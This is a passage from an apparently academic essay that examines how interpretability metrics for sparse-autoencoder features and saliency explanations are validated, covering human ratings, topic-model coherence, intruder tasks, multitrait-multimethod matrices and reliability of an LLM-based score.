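The table also shows low correlations between input metrics and output ratings, and between output metrics and input ratings. If raters had formed one general impression of each feature and used it for both ratings, a metric that predicted one rating would also have predicted the other.

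### Shared words and narrow scores

The raters saw nearly the same material that the metrics use, a problem with the criterion that Li and colleagues don't discuss. IN-EmbCos compares the ten tokens that activate the feature most or contribute most to its activation, and the raters saw the 20 tokens with the greatest effect. On the output side, both used the tokens the feature promotes. The raters were told, in effect, to judge whether the words belonged together, which is close to what embedding similarity measures. Part of the agreement may therefore show only that human judgments of word lists resemble embedding similarity.

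Suppose a feature is active on the first word inside quotation marks. Its top tokens might be *The*, *Why*, *Nobody* and *I*, which look unrelated, so IN-EmbCos would give it a low score. A rater who relied on the token list would agree with that score. But anyone who read a few passages where the feature is active would easily see the pattern.

Li and colleagues' raters had passages for the input side but only the list for the output side, where agreement with the cosine metric was higher (0.67 against 0.56). Material shared by the raters and the metric could explain the difference, although output lists may also be easier to judge. Showing some raters only the passages and others only the lists could test whether the shared material matters. If IN-EmbCos agreed equally well with both groups, it wouldn't matter much.

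The raters also mostly gave scores from 2 to 4 and rarely gave a 1 or a 5. With only three common values, many features must have received the same score from a given rater, and this loss of detail usually lowers a correlation. The narrow range also makes the ratings least informative about the best and worst features, which people often want a metric to find.

A correlation also doesn't show how large the differences are. SAE features scored higher than neurons on every measure, but the gap was smaller in the human ratings than in the other readability measures. A large improvement in IN-EmbCos may therefore make only a small difference to readers.

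Finally, the sample mixed 100 neurons with 100 SAE features, which can create a correlation by itself. If SAE features were one standard deviation better on both the metric and the ratings, the combined sample would show a Pearson correlation of 0.2 even if the two were unrelated within each group. This is too small to account for 0.68, but separate correlations for neurons and SAE features would be useful.

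### What happened with topic models

Li and colleagues took their similarity metrics from topic modelling, a field that has been through a similar validation. A topic model represents each theme by its most probable words. Researchers first judged these models by perplexity, which measures how badly they predict new text. In 2009, Jonathan Chang and colleagues tested the themes on people with a task called word intrusion, in which a person sees a topic's top words plus one word from elsewhere and has to find the odd one out. In *painting*, *paintings*, *casualties*, *painter*, *literary* and *poems*, it is easy to pick out *casualties*, so the topic is coherent. Models with better perplexity tended to do worse on this test.

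Researchers then looked for an automatic score that would agree with people. In *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence* (Newman, Lau and colleagues, 2010), human raters scored topics from two collections of text. Newman and colleagues found that a simple measure of how often a topic's words occur together in Wikipedia agreed with the raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. Li and colleagues' UCI metric uses the same idea.

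A normalised version, NPMI, later became the standard. For two words,

$$\text{NPMI}(x,y) = \frac{\log\dfrac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}}{-\log P(x,y)}$$

It is 0 if the words occur together only as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they always appear together. A topic's score combines the values for all pairs of its top words.

*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reports that developers stopped collecting human judgements once the automatic scores had been validated. The researchers examined 40 papers that introduced neural topic models, a newer type that uses neural networks. All 40 claimed better coherence than earlier models, but none included a systematic human evaluation. The papers relied on studies that had compared the scores with human judgements only for older models.

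Newer neural models produce different kinds of topics from classical ones. In one comparison on Wikipedia articles, the three best topics from a classical model had NPMI scores of 0.27 to 0.39, including one made up of *album*, *band*, *music*, *song* and *released*. The three best from a neural model scored 0.45 to 0.47, including one made up of *spore*, *basidia*, *spores*, *mycologist* and *hyphae*. The fungus words belong together, but most readers would have to look some of them up, and they aren't obviously a clearer topic than the music words. Hoyle and colleagues point out that some neural models score well above the range in which anyone had compared NPMI with human judgement.

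They also give a reason to expect NPMI to overrate neural topic models. Many of these models use word embeddings, which are mathematically close to a summary of how often words occur together, and NPMI measures the same thing. A model could therefore score well by grouping words that generally go together, even if the groups reveal little about the particular collection of texts.

Hoyle and colleagues retested the score by comparing one classical model with two neural ones on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. They tried 164 settings for each model on each collection, kept the version with the highest NPMI, and had crowdworkers rate the topics and do the word intrusion task. In some cases, one model was better by the automatic scores but not by the human evaluations. The relationship found in the original validation no longer held reliably for the new models, though the validation may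 still have been right for the models it tested.

The same could happen to IN-EmbCos. Li and colleagues' ratings cover neurons and one type of autoencoder, in one layer of one small model. Developers have since introduced several other designs, and the correlation of 0.56 may not apply to them. Because the metric uses the studied model's own embeddings, an autoencoder whose features mostly copy groups of similar embeddings could score well for that reason alone, much as a neural topic model can with NPMI. Researchers should collect some new ratings before using the metric to compare new designs.

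### Finding the passage that doesn't belong

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, adapted the intrusion task to autoencoder features. They object to the usual pipeline, in which a language model describes the feature, because a low score may mean either that the feature is unclear or that the description is bad. Their test uses no descriptions and counts a feature as interpretable if people can tell text that activates it from text that doesn't, even if they can't put the difference into words.

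Each question shows a person five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature, and the tokens where it is active are highlighted. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one, and about as many of its tokens are highlighted at random. The score is the share of intruders the person finds, which would average 20% with random guessing.

This is a better criterion than a rating in one respect, because every question has a right answer that doesn't depend on the rater's opinion, so a person can't raise a feature's score by being generous. But if the highlights in the intruder fall on words like *of* and *then*, someone might pick it out because they look random, without understanding the feature.

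On 105 features from SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, people found 64% of the intruders. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. The four activating passages in each question came from the same tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths, and accuracy rose to 78% when they came from the strongest tenth. Li and colleagues' raters saw the tokens with the greatest effect on each feature, so they probably saw the features when they were easiest to interpret.

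Paulo and Belrose then compared the human results with automatic scores for the same features.

| Automatic score | Pearson correlation with human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Example embedding | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | 0.77 |
| Intruder detection by a language model | 0.75 |
| Detection | 0.48 |

Example embedding uses a small model to check whether passages that activate the feature resemble one another more than they resemble other passages. Fuzzing and detection are the scores from the earlier pipeline that rely on a written description. Paulo and Belrose also report a Spearman correlation of 0.83 between people and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on the intruder task. The table doesn't list the language model that produced the 0.75, so the choice of model may account for some of the difference. The choice clearly matters, since a small 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of only 0.52.

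A high correlation between people and language models on the intruder task is partly expected, because both do the same task with the same kind of material. The fuzzing result is more persuasive because fuzzing is a different task that depends on a written description, yet its score matches human accuracy almost as closely as any other score.

Detection correlates much less with human accuracy, and highlighting may be the reason. People saw highlighted tokens in the intruder task, and fuzzing also marks the tokens in question, but detection asks only about the whole passage. The results for example embedding are consistent with this. The off-the-shelf embedding model apparently couldn't interpret the highlights, and its scores had a correlation of 0.42 with human accuracy and 0.60 with detection. After Paulo and Belrose trained it on highlighted examples, the correlation with human accuracy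 rose to 0.78 and the correlation with detection fell to 0.52. If this explanation is right, detection's low correlation with human accuracy would reflect a difference between the tasks, and detection may be a reasonable measure of how recognisable a feature is from whole passages.

The human scores have weaknesses too. The only participants were the two researchers, who know far more about such features than most readers do, and they answered only 10 to 20 questions per feature. With 15 questions and a true accuracy of 64%, the standard error of a human score is about 12 percentage points. Because of this noise, the true correlations are probably higher than those in the table.

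Agreement between the two people was 0.87 on 40 features, with three to five questions per feature. This is surprisingly high, because a score based on four questions has a standard error of about 24 points, and scores that imprecise would normally agree less. Perhaps both people answered the same questions, so an unusually easy or hard question moved both scores in the same direction.

### Questionnaires that measure one general impression

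Word intrusion and the tasks derived from it test what people can do. Researchers much more commonly ask people what they think, often using a questionnaire with separate scales for qualities such as understanding, trust and satisfaction. Separate scales work only if people can tell these qualities apart.

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, studied explanations for software that detects fake product reviews. A language model wrote explanations of the verdicts, using clues that ten people had mentioned in interviews, such as excessive detail or repeated urging to buy. The researchers asked 166 other people to compare these with explanations that only highlighted words in the review. Participants said which was better, and by how much, on questions for six scales.

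Every scale was internally consistent, with alphas from 0.71 to 0.88. But five of the six (satisfaction, trust, understandability, decision support and persuasiveness) were almost impossible to tell apart, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 between them. Only cognitive load, the mental effort an explanation requires, was clearly separate, correlating with the others at 0.21 to 0.35.

A statistical model estimates these correlations between the underlying qualities after allowing for noise in the individual questions. Under a common rule, the Fornell–Larcker criterion, a scale should have more in common with its own questions than with any other scale. This means that the square root of the average share of variance the scale explains in its questions should be higher than its correlation with any other scale. Satisfaction fails the criterion because its square root was $\sqrt{0.75} = 0.87$,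 well below its correlation of 0.99 with understandability.

Naveed and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every rating. The format may have made this worse, because someone who has already decided that the written explanations are better can easily give the same answer to every question. Participants favoured the written explanations on all six scales, but five of the scales overlap so much that this is closer to two findings than to six.

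A metric that correlated with the understandability ratings in this study would correlate almost equally well with satisfaction and trust. The agreement would show that the metric tracks whether people like an explanation, but not whether it tracks understanding in particular. Li and colleagues' ratings for their two sides do seem to measure different things, since each metric agreed with the ratings for only one side. But their raters gave a single score per side, so a high score could mean that the feature was easy to understand or merely that its words looked tidy.

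The participants in the fake-review study also praised the written explanations for being transparent and for giving the reasons behind the verdict. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether those explanations were faithful to the software. The explanations refer to clues that people use to spot fake reviews, but the software may use different ones.

### Why people's judgement can't establish faithfulness

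Jacovi and Goldberg warn about this in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. In their view, anyone who knew enough about a model to judge an explanation's faithfulness wouldn't need the explanation. For much the same reason, nobody can supply a set of correct explanations to compare new ones with. People can judge only plausibility, so a metric that agrees with their judgements measures plausibility, however high the correlation.

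Jacovi and Goldberg extend the argument to comparisons with answers people marked as correct. An explanation method should work for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. If people mark the words that *should* have mattered, a method that faithfully reveals a model's bad reason will score worse than one that hides it.

They also reject better task performance as evidence of faithfulness. In their invented example, a program highlights random content words whenever a model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and they make better decisions. Yet every explanation is false, because the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with the model's answer.

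The argument is convincing against asking people whether an explanation looks faithful, but it doesn't rule out every way of using people. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves describe a test called forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and an explanation, but not the model, and predicts what the model will do. The prediction is checked against the model's actual output, so the person doesn't judge the explanation. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues apply this idea to concept-based explanations and use an automated simulator to make the predictions.

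Forward simulation can show that an explanation is wrong, if the explanation leads people to expect answers that the model doesn't give. Correct predictions are weaker evidence that an explanation is right because, as in Schuff and colleagues' thought experiment, a false explanation can also produce them. Treating them as proof requires what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. They present this as an assumption behind existing research and leave its merits open. It seems doubtful for large networks, which could well reach the same answers through different reasoning.

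Checking a proposed explanation is often easier than finding one, so their first premise is also too strong if it means that people can never check an explanation of something they don't already understand. A person may have no idea what a feature does until someone suggests that it helps the model write possessives. They can then remove the feature and see whether the model predicts *s* after an apostrophe less strongly, as Cunningham and colleagues did. Human judgement still matters because somebody has to decide which experiment would count against the explanation, but the evidence comes from the experiment, and a plausible explanation can fail it.

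People can also judge explanations of models whose workings they already know from another source. For example, someone who knew how Zaman and Srivastava had edited their models would have grounds for calling one explanation more faithful than another. Raters without that knowledge would find both equally plausible, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's point about ordinary raters.

Jacovi and Goldberg think that any explanation simplifies the model and will therefore be wrong for some inputs, so they propose asking whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs. On that view, experiments like the one with the apostrophe feature can provide partial evidence of faithfulness. A rater's opinion still can't provide it, because the rater would give the same opinion of a slightly wrong explanation as of a completely wrong one if both sounded right.

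Li and colleagues respect this limit by using their human ratings as a criterion only for the readability metrics. The six faithfulness metrics that passed the reliability checks were not compared with human ratings. The evidence that they measure faithfulness comes from their correlations with one another and with the readability metrics.

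## What agreement and disagreement between metrics show

Faithfulness has no accepted criterion, so researchers often check a faithfulness metric by comparing it with other metrics. If two metrics rank features in a similar order, they may be measuring the same construct. But they may also agree because they work in a similar way, as two questionnaires can give similar scores because some people tick "yes" to almost anything.

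### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed a way to separate these explanations. The researcher measures at least two constructs ("traits"), each by at least two methods, and tabulates the correlations between all the scores.

Suppose a researcher scores several hundred features for readability and faithfulness. One method is to show a language model each feature's description, with some text that activates the feature, and ask it to rate both qualities. The other method is numerical. It uses the similarity of the feature's top tokens for readability, and the change in the model's output after ablation for faithfulness. These invented results would support the validity of all four metrics:

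| | Judge, readability | Judge, faithfulness | Numerical, readability | Numerical, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, readability | (0.80) | | | |
| Judge, faithfulness | 0.20 | (0.80) | | |
| Numerical, readability | 0.60 | 0.00 | (0.80) | |
| Numerical, faithfulness | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 | (0.80) |

The values in brackets are reliabilities, shown in place of the correlation of each set of scores with itself, which is always 1. Scores from the judge and the numerical method correlate fairly well for both readability and faithfulness (0.60 each). Scores for different constructs are only weakly correlated, even when they come from the same method (0.20).

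If the 0.60s and the 0.20s were swapped, the judge's readability ratings would correlate much more strongly with its own faithfulness ratings than with the numerical readability scores. The judge might be giving high ratings for both to any well-written description. The scores would depend more on the method than on the construct, and none of the four metrics would be a good measure of what it is named after.

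A simple model shows where these numbers come from. Let $c$ be the share of a score's variance that comes from the construct, $m$ the share that comes from the method, and $\varphi$ the true correlation between the two constructs. If the construct, the method and random error are independent of one another, then:

- two methods of measuring one construct correlate at $c$
- one method's scores for two constructs correlate at $m + c\varphi$
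- scores that share neither construct nor method correlate at $c\varphi$
- the reliability of each metric is $c + m$

The table has $c = 0.6$, $m = 0.2$ and $\varphi = 0$. After the swap, $c = 0.2$ and $m = 0.6$. The reliability is 0.80 in both cases, so a reliability check wouldn't distinguish them. The correlation between the judge's readability ratings and the numerical faithfulness scores is also 0.00 in both. A researcher who calculated only that correlation would see that metrics of different constructs are unrelated, but wouldn't know whether either metric measured its own construct well.

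*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which uses the multitrait-multimethod matrix to test ergonomic assessments, lists the usual rules for reading it. Reliabilities should be the highest values. Correlations between two methods of measuring one construct should be higher than correlations between different constructs, even when the same method measures both. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these ideas to 56 AI benchmarks. One consideration it takes from Campbell and Fiske is whether measures of different concepts correlate more strongly than expected when they share a method.

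### The matrix for concept explanations

Li and colleagues built a correlation matrix from the ten metrics that had passed their reliability checks, using Kendall's tau across the 200 features. Six are faithfulness metrics and four are readability metrics based on token similarity.

| Metrics compared | Same construct | Same method | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two faithfulness metrics | Yes | Largely | About 0.5 on average |
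| Faithfulness and readability | No | No | 0.0 to 0.3 |
| Input and output readability | No | Largely | Below 0.15 |

Li and colleagues interpret the first row as moderate convergent validity and the other two as discriminant validity. The results were similar in two other layers of Pythia-70M and in GPT-2 small, where the correlations typically differed by less than 0.1.

The low correlations between faithfulness and readability metrics are weaker evidence of distinct constructs than they seem. Every faithfulness metric disturbs the model's activations, and every readability metric compares tokens, so any comparison between the constructs is also a comparison between methods. The model above shows how much this matters, though Li and colleagues do not make this calculation. If scores are normally distributed, a tau of 0.5 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.71, and a tau of 0.2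 to about 0.31. Suppose readability and faithfulness were the same construct ($\varphi = 1$), with $c = 0.31$ and $m = 0.40$. Two faithfulness metrics would then correlate at $0.31 + 0.40 = 0.71$, and a faithfulness metric would correlate with a readability metric at 0.31, matching the two Pearson correlations above.

Readability and faithfulness are almost certainly different, since a feature can be easy to understand and have no effect on the output. That reason is conceptual, and this part of the matrix adds little evidence.

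The comparison between input and output readability is better evidence. Both measures use the same similarity formulas and embeddings, so a strong effect of the method should have produced a high correlation. The correlation was below 0.15, which suggests that the method has little effect and that the two kinds of readability are nearly unrelated. The methods do differ slightly, because the input tokens come from real text and the output tokens come from forcing the feature on. The result shows that a feature with a clear trigger need not have a clear effect on the output, but it doesn't show that readability metrics are separate from faithfulness metrics.

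The matrix also does not compare any two clearly different methods of measuring faithfulness. Li and colleagues report that faithfulness metrics agree more closely when they disturb the feature in the same way or measure the change in output in the same way. Metrics that differ in both respects, such as ABL-Loss and GRAD-PClass, must therefore agree less than the average of 0.5, and they test convergence better. But even these metrics push the activations along the same direction and give more weight to tokens on which the feature is strongly active. Some of the closest agreement is almost automatic, because the PClass (favoured token) and TClass (actual token) metrics are the same measurement wherever the model predicts correctly.

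The human ratings provide a second method of measuring readability, and their correlation of 0.56 with IN-EmbCos is better evidence of convergence than anything in the matrix. Faithfulness would need a comparable second method, such as a metric based on retraining the model without the feature.

### Saliency metrics that contradict each other

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) had already applied psychometric statistics to faithfulness metrics for heatmaps. The study used one image classifier, with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories. Four saliency methods produced heatmaps for 10,000 test images. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using the classifier, served as a baseline.

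The researchers scored every heatmap with three metrics. Most-relevant-first replaces up to 100 pixels, starting with those the heatmap marks as most important, and averages the fall in the classifier's confidence. A good heatmap should produce a large fall. Least-relevant-first starts with the pixels marked as least important, so a good heatmap should produce a small fall. The third metric, faithfulness, changes one pixel at a time and correlates the effect on confidence with the pixel's marked importance. They calculated it from 100 randomly chosen pixels to save computing time.

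The table gives the Spearman correlations between these scores across images. For every row except the last, the researchers replaced pixels with the dataset's average colour.

| Scores compared | Sensitivity | Gradient × input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness and most-relevant-first | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Faithfulness and least-relevant-first | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
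| Most- and least-relevant-first | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Most-relevant-first with average and random colours | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the metrics generally don't measure the same quantity, but the positive correlations in the third row are even more troubling than that conclusion suggests. A high score is good on most-relevant-first and bad on least-relevant-first, so the two should correlate negatively if they agree about quality. Unless the researchers reversed one of the scores without mentioning it, the 0.77 for SHAP means that heatmaps that do best on one metric tend to do worst on the other.

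A likely reason is that the classifier loses confidence more easily on some images than on others, regardless of which pixels are replaced first. That would raise both scores together. It also fits the finding that frog pictures had better most-relevant-first scores and worse least-relevant-first scores than other classes. If so, both metrics partly measure how easily the classifier loses confidence, which doesn't depend on the heatmap. Subtracting the average drop in confidence for random pixel orders on the same image might remove much of this effect.

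The two orders also produced opposite rankings of the saliency methods. Gradient × input and SHAP ranked highest on most-relevant-first, while the edge detector and deep Taylor ranked highest on least-relevant-first. An edge detector cannot be faithful to a classifier it never uses, so least-relevant-first ranks it too high. Tomsett and colleagues think this happens because edge-like maps give low importance to large areas of uniform colour, which lose little information when replaced with the average colour.

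Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether each metric ranked the saliency methods consistently from one image to the next. They treated each image as a rater, as *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) later did, and used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. The highest alpha for any version of any metric was 0.48, and values below 0.65 are often considered unreliable. Low values may also reflect real differences between images, since one saliency method may be better for frogs and another for trucks. Separating such differences from noise would require scoring the same image repeatedly. They skipped that test because the classifier and the saliency methods are deterministic, but replacing pixels with random colours can still change the scores.

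They studied only one network and one task, and they present the results as an illustration that such metrics *can* be unreliable and inconsistent.

### Disagreements about text

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* opens with an example in which two metrics contradict each other. A classifier labeled the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" as positive, and four interpretability methods scored how much each word had mattered. Sufficiency measures how far the classifier's confidence falls when only the most important words are kept. DFFOT measures the fraction of words that must be deleted, starting with the most important, before the classifier's answer changes. DFFOT ranked LIME's explanation first and word omission's last, while sufficiency did the reverse. The two metrics agreed on second and third place.

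One sentence is weak evidence, since two unrelated rankings of four items will have first and last place swapped one time in 12. The study therefore also tested how often each metric gives a better score to an explanation from a real method than to random word scores. Each test used 8,000 pairs of explanations, and the results are averages over three text collections. For BERT, a language model trained to classify text, the real explanation scored better in 74% of pairs on sufficiency and 68% on DFFOT. Both metrics therefore do better than chance at telling real explanations from random ones, but they may still disagree about which of two real explanations is better.

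Comprehensiveness, which measures how much deleting the important words lowers the model's confidence, did best at 77%. It may have had an advantage because one of the methods that supplied the "real" explanations uses nearly the same calculation, scoring each word by how much deleting it lowers confidence.

Metrics for explanations written in ordinary sentences can disagree even more. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compared two metrics that give yes-or-no verdicts, using about 310 commonsense questions for each of four models. On average, the verdicts differed in 48% of cases.

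Whether that is worse than chance depends on how often each metric passes an explanation. If two unrelated metrics pass shares $p$ and $q$ of the explanations, they will disagree on a share $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$, which is at most $\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + (p-q)^2\right)$. For Llama-70B, one metric passed 94 more explanations than the other, so $p - q$ is about 0.30 and unrelated metrics would disagree on at most 55% of explanations. The two metrics disagreed on 54%. For GPT-4o-mini and Llama-8B, the disagreement rates were also about as high as chance could produce. Only for Mistral-7B, where the metrics disagreed on 36% of explanations and the maximum by chance was 51%, could they have agreed substantially better than chance.

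*DocXEval* (2026) found more mixed results for models that answer questions about documents. Five faithfulness metrics correlated strongly with one another, and a sixth correlated moderately with them. Two others were unrelated to the rest and were also too unreliable to distinguish between explanation methods.

### Noise, a faulty metric or several kinds of faithfulness

When two faithfulness metrics disagree, the scores may be too noisy, one of the metrics may be faulty, or both metrics may work but measure different things.

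Suppose a review calls a film both *brilliant* and *superb*. A classifier gives a 0.95 probability that the review is positive if it contains either word, and 0.50 if it contains neither. An explanation highlights only *brilliant*. With $s$ for the classifier's probability, $x$ for the review and $R$ for the highlighted words,

$$\text{SUFF} = s(x) - s(\text{only } R), \qquad \text{COMP} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R)$$

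An explanation should have a low sufficiency score (SUFF) and a high comprehensiveness score (COMP). Keeping only *brilliant* leaves the probability at 0.95, so SUFF is 0, which is ideal. Deleting *brilliant* also leaves it at 0.95, because *superb* is still there, so COMP is 0 and the explanation seems worthless. Both calculations are correct, and they disagree because *brilliant* is enough for the classifier's answer but not necessary for it.

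In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that most disagreement between faithfulness metrics is of this kind. They rewrite eight metrics in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The metrics differ in these parts, but all check a claim about the model against its outputs. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is one general requirement that leaves the exact claim open. For example, readers can't tell from the highlighting alone whether the answer depends on a highlighted word or whether that word is enough for the answer.

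They also argue that the metrics can't be imperfect measures of one quantity, because each formula defines a different quantity exactly. This is less convincing, because two intelligence tests with different questions also define different scores, yet both may measure intelligence. The argument about unstated claims is stronger, since nobody can check whether an explanation is accurate without knowing what it claims. They make that argument only about explanations that highlight or score parts of an input, but it probably also applies to autoencoder features, where "the model uses this feature" is just as vague.

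The explanations for disagreement lead to different predictions, so experiments can help distinguish them. If noise causes the disagreement, metrics should agree more closely when researchers average more runs or use more data. Noise probably explains the two isolated metrics in DocXEval. It may also explain part of the low correlations for Tomsett and colleagues' faithfulness score, because a correlation calculated from 100 pixels has a standard error of about 0.1. Noise matters most when the things compared are similar, which may be why the SAEBench rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 for very different autoencoders and only 0.08 for similar ones.

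Noise can't explain much of the disagreement between Li and colleagues' faithfulness metrics. Each metric has a reliability of at least 0.9, so correcting for noise would raise their estimated Pearson correlation from 0.71 to at most 0.79, and the remaining differences are stable.

To find out whether a metric is faulty, researchers need cases where the right answer is the same under every reasonable definition of faithfulness. If a classifier relies on a single word, for example, that word is both necessary and sufficient for its output. A metric that scores an explanation higher for leaving the word out is wrong whether faithfulness is defined by necessity or by sufficiency. The edge detector is a similar case, because it would not count as a faithful explanation under any definition.

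If there are several kinds of faithfulness, disagreement between metrics should be repeatable and predictable. Researchers could train some classifiers to rely on one word and others to accept either of two words. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness should agree about single-word explanations of the first group and disagree about those of the second. Nobody seems to have used such an experiment to explain such disagreement.

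Researchers could also build a matrix by measuring each of two constructs, "the answer depends on this" and "this is enough for the answer", in several ways. Tomsett and colleagues' table allows a rough matrix of this kind. Versions of the most-relevant-first test with different replacement colours correlated at 0.57 to 0.77, while that test and the faithfulness score correlated at 0.00 to 0.34 when both used the same colour. We would expect this pattern if the two tests measured different constructs. But the comparison isn't conclusive, because the faithfulness score may be noisy and both versions of most-relevant-first delete the same pixels in the same order.

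Interpreting agreement between metrics requires deciding what counts as a construct and what counts as a method. Li and colleagues' ablation metrics measure what happens when a feature is removed, and their gradient metrics measure the response to a slight increase in it. If these are two methods of measuring faithfulness, the closer agreement among ablation metrics is an unwanted effect of the method. If dependence on a feature and sensitivity to it are separate constructs, that agreement is evidence of convergent validity. The choice depends on what researchers want to know, because the correlations are the same either way.

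Shanklin and colleagues think that the choice between disagreeing metrics should depend on what the explanation is for. In the United States, a lender who refuses credit must state the principal reasons. One method in the official guidance is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who narrowly passed. A metric that compared the applicant with a blank form would measure something else. An engineer who wants to delete a feature safely needs to measure how much the model depends on it, while one who wants to steer with it needs to measure what happens when it gets stronger.

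### What correlations leave out

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, high correlations with other metrics don't make a metric valid. Two metrics may correlate because the fragility of the classifier's answer affects both, as probably happened with the heatmaps, even if neither responds to faithfulness.

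The matrix is still useful despite the objection, because a pattern of correlations can be evidence about causes. But the objection does suggest a more direct test. Researchers can change a neural network or a feature and see whether a metric's score follows, which psychologists can rarely do with someone's intelligence. To test a readability metric, they could combine the compass feature and the apostrophe feature into one that responds to both. People should find the combined feature harder to understand, so a valid metric should give it a lower score. Zaman and Srivastava came close to such a test for faithfulness when they edited models to change the reason for an answer and checked whether the metrics detected the change.

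The requirement that the attribute exists is harder to meet. If Shanklin and colleagues are right, "faithfulness" doesn't name one definite attribute until someone specifies the claim. A metric could then be a valid measure of how much the output depends on a feature, but there would be no answer to whether it is a valid measure of faithfulness in general. Van der Wal and colleagues are less concerned about a similar problem with bias. They point out that research on intelligence has progressed without an agreed definition, and they ask only that researchers state their assumptions. That seems reasonable while researchers are exploring a construct, but less so when people use a single score to decide whether an explanation is acceptable.

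Mechanistic Validity, a 2026 framework for assessing claims about the inside of neural networks, uses a much wider range of tests. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* applies 27 criteria to autoencoder features, drawing on philosophy of science, neuroscience, pharmacology, measurement theory and interpretability research. Several of them concern experiments that a correlation matrix would miss:

- Does removing a "deception" feature reduce deception without damaging other abilities?
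- Does the feature stay inactive on sarcasm and fiction, which resemble deception?
- Does forcing the feature on more strongly produce a steadily larger effect?
- Could another description, such as formal language with negation, fit the feature equally well?

Under the framework, the evidence for typical features is weak in all five areas. Even for strong features, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, much of the evidence comes from forcing the feature to five or ten times its usual strength, which may not show how the model normally uses it. The framework includes a matrix of four ways to find a feature: two separately trained autoencoders, a classifier trained to detect the concept, and an analysis of the model's weights. Of the six possible comparisons, only the one between the two autoencoders has a result. Testing discriminant validity would also require adding a second concept to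 the matrix.

These verdicts mostly reflect missing evidence, and the framework allows for the possibility that many features are real. The ratings are also qualitative, such as "weak" and "partial", with no numerical thresholds, so two assessors might rate the same evidence differently.

The framework assesses features, not the metrics that score them, and a metric can correctly give a high score to a flawed feature. For example, a feature may respond only to apostrophes but be an artefact of the autoencoder, and the model might not use anything like it. A readability metric would be correct to give this feature a high score, but a faithfulness metric would be wrong to do so.

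## Whether an unreliable metric should be dropped before its validity is tested

Li and colleagues excluded LLM-Score, their autointerpretability score, because two runs on the same features gave results that differed too much. They say that they left it out of the validity tests, but their table comparing metrics with the human ratings includes it. These are the correlations with the ratings for the input side:

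| Metric | Reliable enough to keep | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Score | No | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| IN-EmbCos | Yes | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| IN-EmbDist | Yes | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

LLM-Score failed the reliability check, but it agrees with people about as well as IN-EmbCos, the best metric that passed, and far better than IN-EmbDist, which also passed. LLM-Score is slightly ahead of IN-EmbCos on the Pearson correlation and slightly behind on the other two. With 200 features, a correlation of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.04, so none of these gaps means much.

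Random error can hide a relationship with readability, but it is very unlikely to create a correlation of 0.70 across 200 features. LLM-Score's correlation with the ratings therefore suggests that reducing the metric's noise would be worthwhile.

### Averaging repeated runs

The simplest repair is to run the metric several times and average the scores. If the errors are independent, averaging $k$ runs divides their variance by $k$, which is the reasoning behind the Spearman–Brown formula. Solving that formula for $k$ gives the number of runs needed to raise the reliability from $\rho$ to a target $\rho^*$:

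$$k = \frac{\rho^*(1-\rho)}{\rho\,(1-\rho^*)}$$

Li and colleagues plot LLM-Score's reliability without giving the number, but the correlation of 0.70 implies a minimum. Attenuation limits the expected correlation to the square root of the metric's reliability, so the reliability should be at least $0.70^2 = 0.49$, apart from sampling error. At 0.49, the formula gives $k = 9.4$, so ten runs would be enough to pass the 0.9 threshold. The table shows what ten runs would achieve at that reliability and at some higher ones, assuming the human ratings have no noise.

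| Reliability of one run | Reliability of ten runs averaged | Expected Pearson correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

The first row is too optimistic because it assumes that LLM-Score's true scores match the ratings perfectly. But even the last row is well above IN-EmbCos's 0.68, which averaging could hardly improve because that metric is already so consistent. Unless the 0.70 was due to chance, Li and colleagues may have excluded the metric that could have predicted their raters' judgments best.

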